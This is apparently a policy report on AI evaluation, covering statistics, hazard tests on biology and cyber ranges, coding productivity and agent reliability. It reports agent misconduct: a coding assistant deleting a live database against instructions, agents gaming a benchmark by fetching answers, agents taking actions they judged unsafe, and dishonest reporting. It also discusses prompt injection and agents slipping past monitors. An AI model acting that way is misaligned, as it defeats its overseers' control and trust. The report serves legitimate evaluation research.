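The right way to calculate the error also depends on what the tester claims. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. The formula above suits the broader claim because it accounts for chance in which questions the tester picked. It overstates the error for the narrower claim, where the only chance variation is in the model's answers to the same questions. One model may therefore be clearly better than another on a benchmark while the evidence that it is better on all similar questions remains weak.

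Repeating each question also distinguishes tasks a model always fails from tasks it fails only sometimes, which an average score does not. Suppose two models each complete half of their attempts at 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 50 tasks and fails the rest. The second has an even chance on every attempt at every task, so over five attempts at each, it completes about 97 tasks at least once but only about three every time. The second is therefore more useful to an attacker, who may need only one success, and less useful to a company that needs consistent results.

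### Estimating difficulty and ability together

A raw score depends on how hard the questions were. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. In its simplest form, the chance that a model of ability *θ* completes a task of difficulty *b* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of completing the task is 50%. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty and falls to 27% when it is one unit lower. The tester starts with a table showing which models completed which tasks, and software finds the abilities and difficulties that make those results most likely. The chances depend only on the differences between abilities and difficulties, so the tester has to choose a zero point, such as the average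 difficulty.

This lets a tester compare models that attempted different tasks. If one model scores 73% on tasks of difficulty 0 and another scores 50% on tasks of difficulty 1, both have an ability of 1. To put the two sets of tasks on one scale, enough models must have attempted both. A hazard tester could use the method to replace leaked tasks, and a consumer tester could use it to shorten a long test.

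*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the publication that NIST's announcement describes, uses a broader family of statistical models that includes this one. It analyses 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models. A tester who relies on experts to label tasks as "easy" or "hard" may therefore get the order wrong, whether the tasks concern laboratory work or household bills.

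The same theory can help measure transfer. Desai and colleagues took pairs of benchmarks and predicted held-back answers in two ways, giving each model either a single ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy as the probability that a prediction ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. For pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, separate abilities raised this probability by only 0.011 on average, so the two kinds of benchmark seem to measure much the same thing.

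A public programme could run the same comparison on hazard tests and everyday tests to check whether they overlap, rather than assuming that they do. If one ability predicted both sets of results well, the second test would add little information. However, the method assumes that each benchmark measures a single quality, and a relationship that holds among existing models may not hold for the next one.

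### Reporting, software and guidance

Readers can judge a score only if they know how the tester got it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the settings that control the model's output. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result. Where more than one had, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of the groups of results compared. Those groups may not be typical, and the database may lack details that developers published elsewhere. But the gaps are wide enough that a buyer or a safety official should hesitate to rely on a single published figure.

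Shared software can record many of these details automatically. AISI released one such tool, Inspect, in May 2024, and anyone can use it for free. Inspect divides a test into a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model attempts them and a scorer. A tester can replace hacking tasks with billing questions and keep the code that contacts the model, handles errors and logs each run. Singapore's Moonshot is similar. Both tools include many public benchmarks.

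AISI has also released optstop, a free tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. Some tests need fewer questions than others because the standard error is smaller when the score is further from 50%. To get within 5 points either way, a tester needs about 384 questions if the score is near 50% but only about 73 if it is near 95%.

Written guidance is another shared product. In January 2026 NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, on setting objectives, running automated benchmarks and analysing the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at AI developers, organisations that use AI and third-party evaluators.

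Civil rights groups concerned with present-day harm praised NIST's work on valid and reproducible tests in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and asked the agency to expand that work. The Princeton researchers called NIST's draft guidance a solid foundation but wanted it to treat reliability as a goal in its own right, alongside capability.

The international network built its July guide on the same draft, so ten members with quite different priorities now support one set of methods. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), for example, the US centre describes its part in the network as a way to promote American values and counter authoritarian influence.

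However, the guide mainly covers existing automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out red-teaming, propensity tests and studies of how much AI helps people do a task, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. These omissions matter for both catastrophic risk and everyday reliability, since human studies are important for judging biological risk and companies increasingly want agents to do routine work. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

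### Why shared statistics do not settle what to measure

The network's members have not agreed on whether every test should start from a "risk model", which is a theory of how the quality being measured could lead to real harm. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed this as an open question in February 2026. A risk model for a cyberattack might list each step the attacker must complete and identify the one where most people fail. The tester can then check whether AI helps with that step. Without a risk model, a high score on a hacking benchmark may be a poor measure of the danger.

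Many useful tests don't start from a possible harm. A hospital comparing two transcription tools may simply want the more accurate one. Requiring every test to start from a harm would also steer testers towards harms they have already imagined. It wouldn't make the two programmes alike either, because a risk model for wrong energy bills would lead to very different tasks from one for cyberattacks.

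Testers using the same tasks still have to choose which number to report. The network's guide suggests average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* adds that accuracy counts every failure equally, whether an agent formats a table badly or deletes a company's database. Someone has to judge how much worse the second failure is, since this can't be determined by using a larger sample.

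The two purposes sometimes conflict. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for turning down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks penalise it for turning down harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored higher on the first kind tended to score lower on the second. When they predicted answers across one benchmark of each kind, modelling separate abilities improved the result by 0.062, more than for any other pairing of subjects. A biosecurity official might accept a chatbot that turns away some chemistry students, but a school probably would not. They could still disagree about which model was better even if both ran the tests in Inspect and calculated the errors in the same way.

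NIST's latest draft, AI 200-2, sets out a four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A government can therefore pay once for much of the software, statistics and guidance, but it still needs cyber specialists to design hacking tasks and people who understand energy bills to design tasks about those bills.

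## What tests of dangerous capability say about everyday use

Governments already pay cyber and biology specialists for dangerous-capability evaluations, or hazard tests. If the results also showed how well the same model would do ordinary work in a laboratory or a software firm, the public would get some of its everyday testing free. How much the results show about ordinary work depends on how testers design the hazard tests, because the test conditions suit an attacker's use of the model rather than a customer's.

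### How testers build a hazard test

A test of dangerous capability starts with a threat model, a risk model for a deliberate attack that also describes the attacker's skills and equipment. The hardest steps of the attack matter most, so a test of only the easy steps would miss most of the danger. Suppose a novice has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps and a 10% chance of completing a fifth. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.9^4 × 0.1, or about 7%. An AI model that made the four easy steps certain would raise this only to 10%, while one that raised the chance of completing the hard step to 50% would raise it to about 33%.

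Testers cannot ask people to make a real weapon, so they use safe proxy tasks that need similar skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave novices a series of laboratory tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks involved a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. For cyberattacks, the proxy is often a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into.

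Testers then try to get as much as they can out of the model. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and gave every participant four hours of training in how to use a language model.

The last part is a threshold, the result at which a developer or government would act. Researchers have not agreed on where to set it. Hong and colleagues note there is no consensus on how much help to a novice would count as meaningful.

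### The best case and the typical case

Hazard testers try to find the most a model can do, because a model that fails with good tools, a large budget and no filters will probably also fail for an attacker with worse tools, a smaller budget and filters to get around. Such a failure gives the developer some grounds for releasing the model.

Buyers care more about typical performance, but a failure on a dangerous-capability test is useful to them too. A model that cannot plan an experiment when a specialist prompts it is unlikely to do so for a new technician. A success is weaker evidence, since the buyer does not know how much it depended on the tools, the budget or the number of attempts. Newer models fail fewer of these tests, so buyers can learn less from the results than they once could.

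### Written biology tests and laboratory work

Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks and were given no instructions on methods or equipment. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the stand-in virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

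Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Written tests had suggested a larger benefit. Leading models already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, protocol design and troubleshooting, and Hong and colleagues chose the trial's models for their scores on such tests. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted success rates of 27% with language models and 12% without.

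The models may still have helped. So few people finished in either group that the 95% range for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues estimate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all the tasks, they estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, but the range (0.74 to 2.62) still included no effect.

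Results on individual tasks may be more informative for everyday users. Growing cells is a routine skill in biology, and 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% of those without. They also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, but a laboratory that trains new technicians might still think it worth following up.

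Participants' records suggest several reasons why high scores on written tests did not lead to finished work. When people asked for help with assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents, and a novice may not know enough to notice. In most biology benchmarks, experts write the questions in technical language that a beginner would not use. In the language-model group, 40% never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

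All of these problems could also arise outside dangerous biology, such as when a new employee asks a model about an unfamiliar machine, so the reasons for failure are probably more useful to employers than the success rates. The success rates also come from models that are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating them as an estimate of the worst case.

### Simulated networks and real ones

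AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, in which an attack on a company network takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

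A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* from May. Chance could easily explain the difference from the earlier version's result, but the later version also solved a second range that the earlier one had failed to solve.

The Last Ones lacks many of the protections a real company has. It has no active defenders, it lacks common security software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

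AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which has software guarding each machine, tighter controls on administrators and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours, which may be the time of one fast run.)

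Even this range had no human or AI security team. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and the network had no cloud services or real users. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

All of this made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. But AISI thought that better tools, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results, which it called "a floor, not a ceiling". Without knowing how large these opposing errors are, nobody can convert the success rate into the chance of a break-in at a particular firm.

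Peter Haigh, deputty technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his point that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

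Scores are lower on a set of tests that uses real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the commercial evaluator Irregular, reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones, 39% on hard ones and zero on the hardest class. The tasks differ from AISI's in other ways too, so the gap does not measure the effect of realism alone. The model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the labels are a poor guide to how difficult the tasks are for this model.

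Researchers at the RAND Corporation think tests of AI's hacking ability now probably need people defending the network. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) say these tests are much more expensive to build and their results depend on the defenders' skill. The extra money would have some everyday value, because the tests would also show which defences work.

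### Using attack skills for defence

Many organisations could be attacked by an AI system, though most will never buy one to attack a network. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier and to fix vulnerabilities within hours. Even a firm that uses no AI can benefit from that advice.

The same skills can also help software owners find and fix flaws. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of sessions in which nine government organisations used leading models to search their public code, working with specialists from AISI and the NCSC. They found 407 weaknesses and spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per weakness. That cost excludes staff time, and the teams already knew about some of the weaknesses. One flaw would have let an outsider run code on a machine supporting a government digital service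 by posting a specially worded comment. The teams fixed every critical weakness.

This is good evidence that the abilities hazard testers look for are useful in ordinary work, but much weaker evidence that hazard scores help anyone choose a model. With well-designed tools, many of the leading models performed about equally well at scanning code, and the UK Government concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how people used it. Similarly, when AISI used several models to look for flaws in its own research platform, all of them found something worth fixing. A hospital that paid extra for the model with the highest hacking score might therefore gain little.

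Models in the sessions also suggested possible flaws far faster than people could check them. A poorly planned search could therefore leave a security team with more work than before, an effect that a range does not measure.

### Chemistry questions with two uses

DualChem tests AI models on ordinary chemistry that someone could put to harmful use. Scale AI, an American company, developed it with the US government's testing centre. Its 600 questions cover subjects including designing molecules and making compounds. In October 2026, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported Scale's own results for about 30 leading models, which generally answered around half the questions correctly. The best reached about 67%.

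A chemist would take a score of 50% as a warning to check every answer. An official worried about chemical weapons might find it mildly reassuring, although an attacker who could test the answers would do better than the average suggests. The score is therefore somewhat useful to both, though the chemist would like it to be higher and the official would like it to be lower.

The results on caution are more directly relevant to both everyday reliability and catastrophic risk. Models' assessments of how dangerous a question was differed considerably from those of experts, and when a model identified a possible harmful use, it usually answered anyway. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, told FedScoop that the researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Such a model may help someone who intends harm, and may refuse a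 chemist who has a good reason to ask.

Sehwag also described the benchmark as a way to study how much help a novice could get. Its questions alone cannot establish this, because nobody has to carry out the answers. The laboratory trial suggests how much benchmark results can differ from the help a novice gets in practice.

### Coding scores and finished software

People worried about catastrophic risk use coding tests to judge how close AI is to automating AI research, and companies use them to choose tools. The scores have risen quickly. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks leading models can complete 80% of the time has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024.

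Output in the workplace has grown more slowly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for changes among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

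Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as the developer used it more. The company came close to its target only in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. A fivefold rise in task length is consistent with a doubling of pull requests because the two are different measures, but a manager who had used task length to forecast pull requests would have been far too optimistic.

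Most companies should probably expect smaller gains. This company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged experiments, and He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound. It gained hardly anything in the older parts of its software. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved them without comment. Even so, the share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise.

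*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the effects of AI tools from writing code to releasing software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, together raised commits, or recorded changes to code, by 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and releases rose by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the supply of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not.

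Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by what economists call weak links. AI speeds up the writing of code, but people still have to review it and prepare it for release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean no substitution at all. For a single stage that gives equal weight to code *C* and human effort *H*, which is a simplification, output is

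*Y* = (½*C*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3)

If code (*C*) and human effort (*H*) are both 1, output (*Y*) is 1. Raising code by 180%, to 2.8, while human effort stays at 1 raises output to only about 1.24, and even unlimited code would not raise it above about 1.26. The novice attacker with one very hard step faces the same kind of limit, so breaking a job into steps and testing the hardest is as useful to a software firm as to a hazard tester.

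Neither study randomly assigned developers to use AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Demirer and colleagues also could not measure software quality directly, and their data leave out most of the software that companies write for internal use.

A randomised trial would give a better estimate, but such trials have become difficult to run. In METR's first, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, though that result is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) ran a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It estimated that ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI and that new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect.

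METR considers the new data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part for the same reason. The true gain is probably larger than the measured one. METR wants to know how large it is because faster programming could speed up AI research, so in this case an evaluator of dangerous capabilities needs the same field data as an employer.

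### Which results are useful outside hazard testing

Supporters of hazard testing can argue that it also produces information useful to other users. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks in its main cyber suite and used expert estimates for the rest. From these times, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble those in the suite. That is more useful to a manager than a score out of 100. The timings also remain useful when a new model arrives, though AISI has few for its longest tasks.

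Sceptics can reply that customers rarely use AI with its safeguards off, a very large budget and no accountability for mistakes. AISI's own choices give this objection some support. To find out how much AI helps with common workplace tasks, AISI ran a separate pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit rather than inferring the answer from its hazard results.

The evidence favours the supporters' view that dangerous-capability tests also produce things useful to people with no interest in catastrophe. These include the tasks themselves, measurements of how long people take to do them, flaws found in real software, and the reasons people fail to use a model's answers. It is also useful to know when a model fails under generous conditions. The sceptics are right that success rates and model rankings are a poor guide to ordinary work unless someone repeats the test in ordinary conditions.

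Repeating a test on a cyber range can be cheap. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, but a typical run cost $168, so AISI could afford to use it again with the safeguards on and a smaller budget. Adding a security team to watch the network would cost more. Laboratory trials offer no such saving, because every repetition needs another group of volunteers and several more weeks at the bench.

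## What tests of everyday reliability say about catastrophic risk

A hospital or an energy supplier tests an AI agent to find out whether it will do its job properly every day. Governments could get some of their hazard testing cheaply if these tests also gave warning of catastrophe. The tests do give some warning when the danger is that an agent will ignore its instructions or be tricked. They are much weaker evidence about very rare failures and about how much a model could help someone who wants to do harm.

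### How testers measure reliability

An average success rate does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or at random. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore look beyond the success rate. They divide reliability into four qualities, which they took from aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and industrial process control:

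- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness is whether it still works when a tool fails, a database changes its date format or a customer words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it is more confident about the tasks it gets right.
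- Safety, in the study's narrow sense, is how often it breaks the rules of the job and how serious the results are.

Each quality has a score from 0 to 1. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency of outcome is (2*p* − 1)². An airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. An agent that fails every time scores 1, because it is perfectly consistent. Robustness is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1.

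To calculate the safety score, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so an agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.98. They keep this score out of their overall average because averaging could hide a rare disaster. But since severity stops at 1, a serious billing error can count as much as a disaster that kills people. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found that few weight violations by severity at all.

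### What 15 models scored

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results predate GPT-6 Astra. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each task, changed the format of its data and made its tools fail with a probability of 20%. Afterwards, they asked it how confident it was and used a language model to check whether it had broken any rules.

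Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists agents with accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Most agents handled broken tools well but did less well with reworded requests, where scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistency of outcome, presumably because it kept failing the same tasks.

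The most accurate agent was among the worst at telling its successes from its failures. Its confidence was higher for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Newer models stated more realistic confidence levels overall and broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Their evidence comes from two benchmarks with one software set-up each, which is a narrow basis for a claim about the whole industry. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of the first version, also reported consistency of 30% to 75% using a faulty formula that gave a zero to any task with mixed results. The corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87.

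*New Paper* also expects each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before. It therefore rejects the forecast from drawing a straight line through the early results, which would reach perfect reliability in about three years.

### Repeated success

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on independent tries succeeds eight times running only 43% of the time, since 0.9^8 is 0.43. Longer jobs need much higher rates:

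| Success rate per step | 8 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 92% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think high-stakes autonomous work needs accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%. The last column shows how much that range matters for an agent that runs for a thousand steps without a person checking.

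The same arithmetic applies to an agent doing something dangerous, whether for a criminal or because it has escaped control. An eight-step plan with a 90% chance of success at each step has a 43% chance of succeeding overall. If the agent can retry each failed step once, its chance per step rises to 99% and its chance of completing the plan to 92%. Unreliability therefore protects people mainly when a failed step sets off an alarm or can't be repeated. That protection shrinks as agents become more reliable at ordinary work, so hazard testers also have reason to track reliability scores.

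### Why clean tests say little about rare disasters

Suppose an agent causes a serious failure with probability *q* on each trial. The chance of seeing no such failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)^*n*. A tester who sees none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *q* that makes this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05 gives an upper limit on *q* of about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

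A run of 300 clean trials shows only that the failure rate is below 1%. An agent handling a million requests a day at a rate just under that limit would fail nearly 10,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester needs about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials if one of them fails.

The Princeton study is far smaller than that. Five attempts at each of the 26 customer-service tasks make 130 trials, so even a record with no serious violations would show only that an agent's rate of them is below about 2.3%. If all five attempts at a task always had the same result, there would in effect be only 26 trials, and the limit would be about 11%.

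An airline might accept one wrong refund in a million. At a million requests a day, the same rate for a failure that could kill thousands of people would mean one disaster a day. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate from flight hours alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic error.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that failures occur independently, which isn't true when someone is attacking the system. If one wording in a million makes an agent hand over customers' records, random testing will probably miss it, but an attacker can search for that wording and use it every time. The agent will then fail on nearly all of the attacker's requests, however rarely it fails with ordinary customers.

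Clean trials are also poor evidence about what a model will do once its behaviour changes. It may act differently when it detects a test, after an update, or when it first gets access to a real payment system. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a particular date or news event might trigger the same mistake in a million copies of an agent in the same hour, which is unlikely to happen with a million clerks.

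Testing safeguards separately can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden payment in fewer than 1% of cases, a monitor misses fewer than 1% of those attempts, and the bank misses fewer than 1% of what gets past the monitor. Three sets of 300 trials without a failure would support those figures, which multiply to less than one in a million. But the combined figure is too low if the same disguise fools both the monitor and the bank, and a capable agent trying to get the payment through would look for such a disguise.

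### Obeying limits, resisting tricks and reporting honestly

Reliability tests are most useful for judging catastrophic risk when they check whether an agent follows its instructions. The customer-service rules in the study by Rabanser and colleagues forbid unauthorised changes and require the agent to verify a customer's identity. The study also cites a real case in which a coding assistant made by Replit, a software company, deleted a live database despite instructions not to touch it. If an agent ignores limits on routine work, there is good reason to worry about what it would do with more power, and evaluators don't need weapons expertise to test for this.

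Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for watching it act. In several of the benchmarks in the *Taxonomy* review, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. Adding safety instructions to the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5–10%.

Princeton's researchers found a related problem while checking their own GAIA results. In many cases, an agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers. Some file names also revealed which benchmark the agent was taking. The researchers blocked these routes because they spoiled the scores, but a tester concerned about loss of control would want to keep the logs, since they show agents finding ways to a high score that their testers never intended.

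Testers can also test for caution in an ordinary professional task. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), a model working in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection can inspect safety evidence before launching a system, or launch without inspecting it. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150 and cancelling earns nothing, so launching without inspecting the evidence gains points on average only if the chance of success is above 60%. The test has 900 versions, which differ in, for example, how easy the evidence is to find. The result would be useful both to a hospital and to someone deciding whether to let a model run experiments unsupervised.

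Resistance to hostile input matters for both everyday reliability and catastrophic risk, because the same instruction hidden in a web page or email could make an agent leak a customer's address or attack a power company. But tests of this resistance are not interchangeable with other safety tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 through four agent-safety benchmarks. The three benchmarks with enough results to compare ranked the same 18 models differently.

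Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored highest for safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but was near the bottom at resisting hidden instructions. Wang and colleagues calculate AgentHarm's safety score as 1 minus the share of the harmful task that the agent completed, so a model that tries to do harm and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. A high score that reflects failed attempts would be a bad reason to trust the next, more capable version.

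Two tests of compliance with harmful requests agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, supports a broader link, because models that followed instructions better were generally safer under both innocent and hostile conditions. However, it excluded runs that the agent failed to complete, and some models still acted on unchecked assumptions.

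Honest reporting is the other area where tests of everyday reliability help in assessing catastrophic risk. An agent that reports a failed backup as complete is a nuisance to a small firm. The same behavior in an agent that helps with safety research could lead people to trust a dangerous system. Confidence scores can't separate a lie from an honest mistake, so the tester has to compare the agent's report with the log of what it did.

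### Bias, tone, factual slips and emotional reliance

Other everyday tests have little bearing on catastrophic risk. A recruitment tool can discriminate against older applicants without being useful to a terrorist, and a polite chatbot may be able to provide detailed information about viruses. A study of whether lonely users come to depend on a chatbot has to follow them for weeks, and its results would be poor evidence of how well the model can hack. These tests deserve public money for the harm they can prevent now, but a government should not also count them as work on catastrophic risk.

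Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a partial exception. A sycophantic model can reinforce a customer's mistake, and it could also tell its supervisors that a risky plan is fine.

Factual errors tend to become rarer as models become more capable, so a developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, is named after this practice.

 

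### Safety scores that follow general capability

Ren and colleagues combined 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, using the single dimension on which the models differed most. They measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A positive figure in the table means that more capable models tended to get safer scores.

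| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
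| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

About half the safety benchmarks had high correlations. For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82.

The top and bottom rows matter most for a shared testing programme. Models that did better on truthfulness also tended to have more knowledge that would be useful for making weapons. A sudden rise in everyday scores could therefore be an inexpensive signal that a model needs a hazard test, but it should not be taken as reassurance.

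These are old models, and the correlations may have changed. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the work, says that truthfulness followed capability less closely among weaker models, and that the same might prove true of sycophancy. A reader objected there that correlation ignores the size of the gain. If scores rise only from 80 to 82 as models improve, the correlation can be perfect even though the developer has little progress to claim.

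Later studies support the general warning more than the individual figures. Wang and colleagues found that one safety score's correlation with general knowledge fell from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), which compared 22 models, attributes differences in safety largely to how developers trained the models for safety and special tasks, not to capability alone.

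In their 2024 analysis, Ren and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's confidence and the result. Rabanser and colleagues use a version of the Brier score to measure predictability, which makes up a third of the overall Princeton reliability score. Some of the small gain in reliability may therefore be a gain in accuracy.

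### Ordinary failure and hidden danger

Narayanan and Kapoor are among those who argue that a catastrophe could result from ordinary unreliability when more is at stake. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), they and three colleagues told the US testing centre that an agent can threaten the systems it works on without hostile goals or a hostile user. An agent that issues refunds inconsistently has the same fault as one that runs an industrial plant inconsistently. Errors can also spread when one agent relies on another's output.

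This account explains accidents well, but it leaves out misuse and agents with harmful aims of their own. A criminal wants an agent that is consistent and copes with broken tools, so better reliability can make misuse more dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent could score well on their measures "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent".

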